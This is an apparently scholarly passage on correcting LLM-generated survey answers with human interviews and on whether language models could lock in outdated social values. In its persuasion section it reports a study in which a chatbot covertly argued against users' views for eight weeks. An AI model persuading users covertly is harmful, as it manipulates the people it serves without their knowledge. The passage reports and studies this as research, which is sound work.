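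*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows how much the weight matters, using GPT-4o's predictions for about 2,000 people on 68 questions from behavioural economics. With the weight λ set to 1, the model failed to improve precision on 58 questions and made the estimate worse on 37 of those. The best weight was zero on 26 questions. Even with the best weights, the model reduced the average squared error by only 3.6%, and by 1.5% in a second test on the 2024 Cooperative Election Study.

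Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the correction on two large American surveys, using 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. Their large file held more than three million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Wei and Zhu predicted answers from traits that all the surveys record, such as age, race, education, occupation and income, and compared language models with conventional statistical models. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size. A gain of 10% means that 1,000 interviews with the correction are as precise as 1,100 without it.

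| Source of the predictions | Opinion questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier waves | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical model trained on the same wave | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

For a survey of 3,544 people, the size of the 2022 General Social Survey, a gain of 2.8% is equivalent to about 100 interviews. That is probably an upper estimate, since Wei and Zhu picked the best language model after seeing the results. Pollsters who weight their samples to the census already use much of the same information, so they may gain less.

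Language models have a clearer advantage when a question is new and there are no past answers to train a statistical model on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers. A statistical model needed nearly 1,000 training answers to do as well, and reached only 0.33 with 100.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, report a benefit that looks much larger. They tested questions about how many calories people had eaten, whether people were better off than their parents had been at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four small models predicted the answers, using four methods. Without correction, the methods missed the true average by 35% to 86% of its value. A crude baseline, which used random answers for the opinion questions and the previous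 day's answers for diet, missed by only 24%. After a correction based on 100 human answers and the best weights, the methods' average error was 3% to 5%.

Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. The average weight on the model's predictions was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the Supreme Court estimate was almost entirely the human average. Adding the predictions raised the effective sample size by as much as 14% for diet but by only 1% to 6% for the two opinion questions, making 100 interviews on those questions about as good as 101 to 106.

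The money saved is correspondingly small. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. If all of that money went to interviews, a 3% gain would be worth $600, before subtracting the cost of running the model.

Pollsters can save more by collecting more answers to some questions than to others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan set the number of answers to each question in proportion to √A, where A is the variance of y − λf. If 1,000 answers were divided between a question with A = 0.04 and one with A = 0.24, the first would get 290 and the second 710. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used past surveys to predict A from each question's wording. Together with the correction, this way of dividing the answers reduced the average squared error by 11.4% in their first test and 10.5% in the second.

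The language model probably contributed little to this. In the first test, its predictions lowered the average variance by only about 4%, so A was nearly the same as the ordinary variance of people's answers. A pollster could get much of the benefit by asking more people the questions whose answers usually vary most.

### What a model is worth on its own

A pollster with no interviews can use the standard-error formula to estimate roughly how many people a silicon sample can replace. If a share p of the public holds an opinion and the model's typical error in estimating that share is e, the model is about as accurate as a random sample of p(1 − p)/e² people. For an evenly divided question and a typical error of 7 points, that is about 50 people, however many answers the model produces.

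Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a more careful version. They took questions with known human answers and built a confidence interval around the model's average for each. As they added synthetic answers, the intervals narrowed and eventually missed the human average too often. They estimated the model's worth as the largest number of synthetic answers that avoided this, adjusted for extra width they had built into the intervals.

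On 385 Pew questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was worth about 58 human respondents. A random survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is too large for a national estimate. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, all eight were worth around 20 people or fewer. The models are old, but newer ones wouldn't necessarily do better, since GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4o on the Pew questions.

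These figures can't be added to a survey's sample size. Combining 500 interviews with GPT-4o isn't equivalent to having 558 interviews, because once the interviews exist, the model's contribution depends on how well it predicts individual people's answers.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Human answers can also improve the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, in this case on survey questions and people's answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) did this with more than 3,000 questions from Pew's panel and the answers of 22 groups. Fine-tuning reduced W, the distance from the human distributions, by 32% to 46%, and the improvement carried over to questions, groups and survey waves not used in training. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a similar result for experiments, in which two small models trained on 2.9 million answers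 predicted new studies with 26% and 30% less error than GPT-4o.

The benefit of fine-tuning depends heavily on how close the new question is to the training data. Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned models on earlier waves of each survey. For diet, where the earlier wave had asked the same question, the error was 7%, compared with 88% for a model prompted only with people's demographic details. The two opinion questions were new, and compared with the demographic prompt, fine-tuning lowered the error from 48% to 34% on one but raised it from 31% to 63% on the other. Models trained on the large Pew collection did no better overall than the demographic prompt on these two questions, and missed average calorie intake by 181%.

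There is less evidence on whether the gains last. A model can do well on a later wave without following changes in opinion, because most answers barely change between waves. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* leaves changing opinion as an open question. Wei and Zhu trained a Qwen3 model on surveys up to 2021 and tested it on the 2022 General Social Survey, where it didn't beat the best model that had only been prompted.

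Fine-tuning had mixed results when Bafna and colleagues tested their models on the next year's Baltimore survey. They ranked neighbourhoods by the share of residents who would "never consider" them. The ordinary model's ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the human one, while two fine-tuned versions scored 0.33 and 0.74. A pollster who tried only one of the fine-tuned versions could have concluded that fine-tuning works or that it does harm, depending on the version.

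Fine-tuning and correction also draw on the same pool of human answers. A model trained on someone's answer will predict that answer unusually well, so its error for that person will understate its error for everyone else. The pollster has to use separate people for each purpose, or rotate them so that each person's answer is predicted by a model that wasn't trained on it. With 1,000 human answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. For a single new opinion question, there seems to be little reason to use even 200 for fine-tuning.

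### When to interview again

The correction is only as current as the interviews. In the worked example, the pollster subtracts 7 points because the model was 7 points too high when the interviews took place. If support then rises from 55% to 61% while the model's predictions stay at 62%, the pollster still subtracts 7 and reports 55%, which is 6 points too low. The uncorrected figure would happen to be only 1 point too high.

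If opinion moves by D points and the model's predictions move by r · D, the error is

(1 − r) · D.

Asking the model about the new year might make r greater than zero, but it is safer to assume that r is zero. For the largest changes in Saha and colleagues' study, the models typically predicted about a third of the change, which would leave an error of 4 points here. On several political subjects they got the direction wrong about half the time, and predicting a change a third as large in the wrong direction would make the error 8 points. Verasight found that live news didn't make its silicon sample more accurate.

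The pollster then needs to decide how soon to repeat the interviews. Let E be the largest error they can tolerate, M the 95% margin of error of the corrected estimate, and v the number of points by which they expect opinion to move each year. Sampling error uses up M, which leaves E − M for change, so they should interview again after

T = (E − M)/v years.

If opinion moves no faster than expected, the total error stays within E at least 95% of the time. In the example, M is 3.5 points.

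| Expected change per year | Interview again, if E is 5 points | Interview again, if E is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | After 7½ years | After 2½ years |
| 1 point | After 18 months | After 6 months |
| 2 points | After 9 months | After 3 months |
| 6 points | After 3 months | After 1 month |

If E is smaller than M, the estimate isn't precise enough even on the first day, and the pollster needs more interviews.

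Larger samples allow longer gaps, but they quickly become poor value. With 2,000 interviews, M falls to 1.8 points. At 2 points of change a year and a tolerance of 5, the estimate then lasts 19 months instead of 9, for four times as many interviews. Since M shrinks with √n, the fewest interviews per year come from choosing n so that M is two-thirds of E. The remaining third is for change, which simplifies the rule to

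T = E/(3v).

With a tolerance of 5 points and opinion changing by 2 points a year, that means about 550 interviews every 10 months. If each survey has a large fixed cost, somewhat bigger and less frequent surveys make sense.

Choosing v is the hard part. Past waves of the same question are the best guide, and the fastest change they show is safer than the average, because opinion often stays still for years and then moves quickly. A new question has no past waves, so the pollster has to borrow a figure from similar questions. No annual pace accounts for a sudden shock, so the pollster should treat the old correction as expired after a war, a scandal or a court ruling that bears on the question.

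A few extra interviews are often not enough to detect change. With 200 new interviews, the difference between the old and new corrections has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss a real 6-point shift more than half the time. Detecting a shift of that size reliably takes more new interviews than the original 500, which would be enough for a new survey.

Old surveys are still useful for planning how many interviews a question needs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that A, which determines that number, was very stable from one wave to the next. But A measures how much the model's errors vary between people. The pollster also has to subtract the average error, which changes whenever public opinion shifts and the model's answers don't.

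### What remains wrong after the correction

A single correction for the whole population can leave large errors within groups. Suppose a model overstates support by 2 points among Democrats and 12 points among Republicans, and the two groups are the same size. The average error is 7 points. Subtracting it from both makes the Democratic figure 5 points too low and the Republican figure 5 points too high. If support is really 40 points higher among Democrats, the corrected figures show a gap of only 30. Mozer shows that this kind of error doesn't shrink as the number of interviews grows.

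Krsteski and colleagues found that, on the diet question, a single overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each group, which requires enough interviews in each one. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 500 will include about 25 of its members. With the same spread of differences as before, the standard error for that group is 0.40/√25, or 8 points. Pollsters can interview extra people from small groups, but this removes much of the saving from using a silicon sample.

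The correction doesn't fix the synthetic respondents either. It adds the same number to everyone's answer, so within-group variance and the correlations between questions don't change.

In a vaccination study, *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026) used real respondents' answers to guide the prompts, hoping to use the synthetic answers in epidemic simulations. The models generally reproduced the distributions of beliefs, perceived risks and behaviour, but were worse at reproducing how these varied together within a person, which matters for simulating who gets vaccinated.

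A pollster can instead correct a particular relationship, such as the link between education and support for a policy, by comparing its predicted and real strength among the people interviewed. The gains are usually even smaller than for averages. On the opinion questions, Wei and Zhu's best statistical model increased the effective sample size by 7.5% for averages, but by only 1.3% to 2.7% for links with sex, age, education and race. Each relationship also needs its own correction, and the interviews must include every question involved.

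## Whether models hold outdated values in place

Fresh interviews can correct a pollster's estimate, but they don't change the answers the same model gives to its other users. Some AI researchers worry that those answers could cause value lock-in, in which a society's values stop changing or change much more slowly. If millions of people rely on a model that has learned older values, the model might keep those values common for longer than they otherwise would be.

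The worry that models hold outdated values in place rests on three claims that people often confuse: that a model's picture of opinion is old, that the model can't represent how opinion changes, and that it slows or stops change in society. The third claim is separate from the first, since a model could be ten years out of date and influence nobody, or be up to date and still slow change because people treated its answers as final. The repeated surveys discussed earlier give fairly good evidence that models understate change between years and weaker evidence that their picture of opinion is old, but neither result shows any effect on society.

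### Predicting how people change their minds

Besides naming different years in the prompt, researchers can test whether a model can represent change by giving its synthetic respondents new information and seeing whether they change their answers as people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) did this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters received balanced briefings on five policy areas and discussed them, answering the same questions before and after. Wali and Tayyab gave the briefings to personas with the voters' traits, using five models, three of them on a smaller sample. The table shows the change in hostility towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 10.

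| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

No model came close to matching the human change. GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile, and three other models overstated the human change by a factor of five to seven. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, but its answers still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47.

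Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both predicted that hostility would fall by 0.75, more than three times the fall among the people who had discussed politics. This suggests that the models were partly reacting to the extra text in the prompt, whatever it was about. The comparison slightly favours the people, since the models in the main test received the briefings without any discussion. Still, the results are more evidence that models represent change badly, and they show that models sometimes predict too much change.

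### From "value lock" to experiments

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the term "value lock" for the risk that language models could hold outdated values in place in society. They criticised the race to build ever larger models, partly because training text stays fixed while social views change. Social movements often change how people write about a subject. The Black Lives Matter movement, for example, led to more Wikipedia articles about shootings of Black people. A model trained before such a change would keep reproducing older, less inclusive views of the subject.

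Later that year, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) listed value lock-in among many other risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They argued that a model preserves the norms of one community at one moment unless its developer keeps updating it. They cited research in which newer training text improved a model's predictions of later writing, while increasing the model's size alone did not. This supports the claim that models go out of date, but they had no data on whether models affect society as they argued they could, by making it harder to reclaim a term or introduce more inclusive language.

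Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to turn the worry into something researchers could experiment on. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two versions of Llama 3 for each of nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for the people of each period in three tasks:

- *Follow*: an AI system has to keep its values close to those of the stand-in as the centuries pass.
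- *Predict*: the system scores better the closer its values are to those of later centuries.
- *Coevolve*: the system learns from the stand-in, and the researchers also train the stand-in on the system's output. They then compare the resulting path with the historical one.

*ProgressGym* also argues that following people's values is not enough, because a system that mirrors current values still reinforces them. The experiments provide little evidence about present-day chatbots, though. Llama 3 learned from modern text before any medieval text, so even its thirteenth-century version probably carries some modern values. Each step also covers a century, while developers release new models every few months. The scoring for *Predict* and *Coevolve* counts closeness to later centuries as progress, so a system that held back a change for the worse would lose points.

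### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find the loop in practice. The paper proposes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn the strengthened beliefs in the next round of training, until the population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. It supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

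In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. The person treats that estimate as independent evidence, although their own belief is already part of it. Each round therefore counts the same evidence again, and everyone becomes more confident than the observations justify. With N − 1 people, the group locks in a false belief if

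(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction meets the condition, which Qiu, He and colleagues call relatively weak. But this assumes that the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are, and they acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If the AI gives each of its users a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also has one fixed true answer, so it describes how a group could settle on a mistake, but not how opinion on a matter of values could fail to keep up with change.

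The simulation used GPT-4.1 nano to play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included population decline and political spending by companies. In each round the authority summarised everyone's beliefs, and the simulated people updated their own after hearing the summary. On all four topics, their beliefs ended up close together near one end of the scale. On whether the late Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds.

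The simulated people were told to trust the authority and received no outside news, so their convergence isn't surprising. Synthetic respondents also tend to be too alike to begin with. The average moved from 0.5 to 0.9, so old opinion did not stay in place. Summarising everyone's views doesn't by itself explain a move to one extreme, so GPT-4.1 nano's own leanings may have contributed.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu, He and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from the chats, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and picked out the 2.5% most connected with morality, politics or religion. To measure how diverse people's messages were, they drew pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. The score is

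D = 1 − log(average of |T|/|B|) / log|T|,

where |T| is the number of concepts in the tree and |B| the number on the shared branch. If the tree held a million concepts and each pair shared a branch of 1,000, D would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Identical concepts score 0 and unrelated ones score 1.

Diversity on value-related concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version. Diversity turned downwards after all three switches they could test, although most alternative measures showed no clear effect for the last one.

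They also followed the heaviest users individually, controlling for factors such as date, language and length of conversation. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure, based on 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

These results could have other causes. For example, people may bring different work to a new version because it is better at certain tasks. Qiu, He and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped, and they call the evidence preliminary. The measure also reflects what people write about, not what they think. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion use many of the same concepts, so a fall in D doesn't mean that people agree more. A drop after an update also can't show that the new version learned its views from earlier users, which a feedback loop would require.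 Qiu, He and colleagues suggest running a randomised experiment next, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Whether models carry dated values

Models hold outdated values in place only if they carry dated values, people adopt those values, the changed opinions enter later training, and this loop outweighs everything else that changes opinion.

The evidence on dated values is mixed, and the tests with repeated surveys mostly measured a model's estimates of other people's opinions. For lock-in, the values reflected in a model's advice matter more. A model could correctly estimate that half the public supports a policy and still recommend it to everyone.

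Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) come closer to measuring this in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*. They gave seven models two questionnaires about morals and values, using 200 random personas. About 60% of the answers to a typical question fell on a single option out of six. Around 90% of answers about harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring options, compared with 62% to 68% of answers about group loyalty, authority and purity.

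"Inertia" here means that an answer stays the same when the persona changes, not that it stays the same over the years. Some agreement across personas is reasonable, since most people also think it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal. Some answers did change with the persona. Scores for tradition, on the six-point scale, rose from 2.5 for non-religious personas to 4.3 for Orthodox ones. The models are old by now, but the finding matters for lock-in because a model that gives nearly everyone the same moral answer could push many people in the same direction. To find out whether that direction is towards the past, researchers would have to compare dated surveys with the answers that successive models give without a persona.

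### How far people take up a model's views

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a single conversation in which the model openly argues for one side. Models would more likely hold outdated values in place through small influences over a long time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both kinds of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

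| | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Models can persuade people who agree to argue with them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But a chatbot can't make anyone argue with it, and Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that there is no evidence so far that AI persuasion works outside studies.

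A shift of one point in eight weeks could still matter if it kept adding up. If someone starts on one side of a yes-or-no question and the chatbot argues for the other, the gap is 100 points. Closing 1% of the remaining gap every eight weeks would close about 6% in a year. That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary chatbot, which isn't told to argue. The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. And the covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed different people in opposite directions, while lock-in requires most people to be pushed in the same direction.

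Studies disagree about whether a model changes people's opinions when it isn't arguing a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue a side persuaded people, but models that only gave information had no detectable effect. The estimate for the information-only models was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to look for. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), by contrast, reports that voice conversations shifted opinion in every condition, including one where the model was non-directive.

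*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a more personal focus. The shift would need continued use to last, and a more personal focus isn't obviously an older value.

A convincing test would randomly assign people to use or not use an ordinary chatbot for a year or more and measure their values throughout. It would need to cover several topics, because people may be easier to influence on subjects they have never thought about than on policies they already have a view on.

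### How changed and simulated opinions could enter training

If chatbots do change what people think, some of that change will reach later models through what people write. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this from "model collapse", in which models get worse because they train on other models' output. Developers can try to filter out machine-written text, but text that a person wrote after a chatbot influenced them is much harder to filter out because it looks like any other human writing. The same paper notes that nobody has yet studied the full loop, in which models change what people write and that writing is then used to train models.

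Some evidence suggests that people pick up models' wording. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that a model's phrasing can become the normal way to express an idea once people and institutions reuse it, but acknowledges that the studies behind this argument mostly cover word choice in English academic and professional text. People can adopt a model's wording without adopting its values.

Simulated opinion could also enter training without first changing anyone's mind. The best-documented route is through ratings given by models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model compares possible answers, and the developer trains another model towards the ones it rates higher. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method gives the rating model a list of written principles. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts both methods among the feedback loops in generative AI. These ratings replace human judgments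 with simulated ones, but developers don't usually claim that the ratings represent the public.

Labelled data is a similar case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes social scientists using models to decide whether a post is "toxic" or "pro-democratic". The model's interpretation then becomes part of the dataset, and later researchers may treat it as the truth. A content filter trained on those labels would spread the interpretation further.

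In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on the preferences of synthetic Democratic and Republican users. They created these users from real Pew survey answers in Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA. The experiment tested how feedback changes a model, but it also shows how easily old opinions can become a training target, since the survey answers were at least three years old when used for training in 2026.

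Using synthetic respondents to test messages or consult the public is less directly connected to model training. Campaigns and companies already test messages on synthetic personas, while simulated deliberation for democratic consultation is a proposal that Wali and Tayyab attribute to other researchers. There seems to be no public record of a developer training a model towards the results of a silicon sample, but a published result could still reach a training set by accident. For example, Axios's story based on Aaru's simulation is now part of the news text that a later model might learn from.

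### How strong the pull would have to be

Even a complete loop would matter little if wars, laws, price rises and new generations changed opinion much faster than models held it back. A small invented model shows what that depends on. Suppose that opinion on some question would drift by d points a year without AI, and that each year the model pulls it back by a fraction a of the gap between public opinion and the model's position:

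yearly change = d − a · gap.

If the developer never retrains the model, opinion stops moving when the gap reaches d/a. With d = 2 and a = 0.05, it stops 40 points from the model's position and takes about 14 years to get halfway to that point. After five years, opinion has moved about 9 points instead of 10, and an ordinary survey couldn't detect the difference.

Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the model so that it is always L years behind. If opinion moves at a steady pace of s points a year, the gap is s · L, so s = d − a · s · L, which gives

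s = d/(1 + aL).

With a five-year delay, opinion moves 1.6 points a year, or 80% of its normal pace. It slows down but never stops.

| Share of the gap the model closes each year (a) | Opinion stops if the model is never retrained (d = 2) | Pace if 2 years behind | Pace if 5 years behind | Pace if 10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | After 200 points, so never in practice | 98% | 95% | 91% |
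| 0.05 | After 40 points | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.20 | After 10 points | 71% | 50% | 33% |

Retraining helps less if the new training text contains the output of earlier models. Suppose that a share c of the relevant text comes from the model's predecessor of L years ago, and the rest comes from people writing at that time. Some of the opinions are then L years old, some have passed through an earlier model and are 2L years old, and so on. The average delay becomes

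L/(1 − c).

If half the text comes from the earlier model, a five-year delay becomes ten years, and the pace falls from 80% to 67%. If four-fifths of the text comes from it, the delay is 25 years and the pace is 44%.

The value of *a*, the share of the gap closed each year, matters most, and nobody has measured it for ordinary chatbot use. The covert chatbot closed about 1% of the gap in eight weeks, or roughly 0.06 a year if none of the effect faded. For a chatbot that isn't arguing, a value of 0.01 or less may be more realistic, in which case even a model ten years behind would slow opinion change by less than a tenth.

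This illustration also assumes that the outside push stays the same however far opinion falls behind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, make a different assumption. In their model, from Google DeepMind, each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's past values and pulls them back towards those values. Meanwhile, changing circumstances pull people towards the values that would suit them best, and this pull gets stronger the further behind people are. At a steady pace of change, people trail their circumstances by

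(α + λ)/(λ · w) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w how strongly circumstances pull. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), people are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. But their values still change as fast as their circumstances do.

Under this assumption, even an assistant that never updated wouldn't stop values from changing. With λ = 0 in their equations, values still move at w/(α + w), or a third, of the pace of circumstances. Whether change stops completely therefore depends on whether the pressure for change builds up as opinion falls behind. That pressure may build up for some values and not for others. For example, disapproving of working mothers probably becomes harder as more families need two incomes.

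Tomašev and colleagues do find a lasting slowdown when circumstances themselves depend on opinion, as laws and institutions partly do. People change slowly, so institutions change slowly, which gives people less reason to change. They call this "double stagnation". If institutions follow opinion at rate κ, the pace of change becomes

v/(1 + (κ/w) · (1 + α/λ)),

where v is the pace set by outside causes alone. With κ equal to w and the other default settings, change runs at half of v without the assistant's pull and at a third with it.

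None of these numbers comes from data, and a "step" has no fixed length in years. To test whether models outweigh other causes, researchers would have to compare how fast values change between heavy and light chatbot users who are otherwise similar, or between places that gained access at different times. The latest published wave of the World Values Survey is too old for either comparison.

### Replies to the worry

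The most obvious remedy is to retrain models regularly. In the illustration, a model with no delay has no effect on the pace of change. Tomašev and colleagues likewise find that an assistant that updates quickly delays people's recovery from a sudden change in circumstances much less, although they warn that rapid updating could make its behaviour swing back and forth.

*ProgressGym* objects that a model which follows current values still reinforces them. This objection holds only if people become more confident and harder to persuade when they hear their own views from a chatbot, as they do in the mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

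Retraining also has to update models' values as well as their facts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have worked extensively on updating facts but have done little on changed norms. Human raters may help, because they judge answers by the standards of the year they work in, and developers lose some of that benefit when they replace the raters with a model. Researchers could fairly easily test whether retraining keeps values current by asking each new release the same value questions and checking whether its answers change along with the results of repeated surveys.

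Models might also lean ahead of the public on some values, as their tilt towards self-expression suggests. Suppose a model is L years behind but leans k points towards the newer opinion. The pace of change is then

(d + a · k)/(1 + aL),

which is faster than d whenever k is greater than d · L. With a drift of 2 points a year and a five-year delay, a lean of more than 10 points would speed change up. At 20 points, opinion would move 2.4 points a year. A model could therefore speed up change on gay rights while slowing it on another subject. This may not reassure people who worry about lock-in, since a company's product would still be moving public opinion. To test it, researchers need to measure the model's lean on each question separately and then see whether users move in that direction.

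Competition between models could prevent any single set of values from dominating. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback that came 90% from synthetic users of one party and 10% from the other. The two models in a pair then chose different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model family. People may also sort themselves between models by party. In a related experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude.

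But competing models could also hold each group near its own old opinions. Törnberg and colleagues tested pooling feedback from everyone as a remedy for political division, but this would make the models more alike. In a small trial, it cut the share of differing answers from 32% to 4%. The 90–10 split was deliberately extreme, and they haven't shown that people choose between models because of the differences that feedback creates. Testing this reply would require following commercial models over several releases to see whether their values move apart and whether their users' values do the same.

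Finally, some stability may be good. Tomašev and colleagues find that a strong pull towards past values does little harm when circumstances change slowly, and gives people consistency. Not every change is an improvement. Many people would have welcomed something that slowed the rise in approval of army rule in Bangladesh, for example.

However, the pull in the illustration affects good and bad changes alike. With a = 0.05, a model that is never retrained would undo 22% of a one-off jump in opinion within five years, whether people had panicked or had learned something. Surveys of users and non-users before and after major events could show whether real models mainly dampen short-lived swings or also hold back lasting change, but not which of those changes a society should want.
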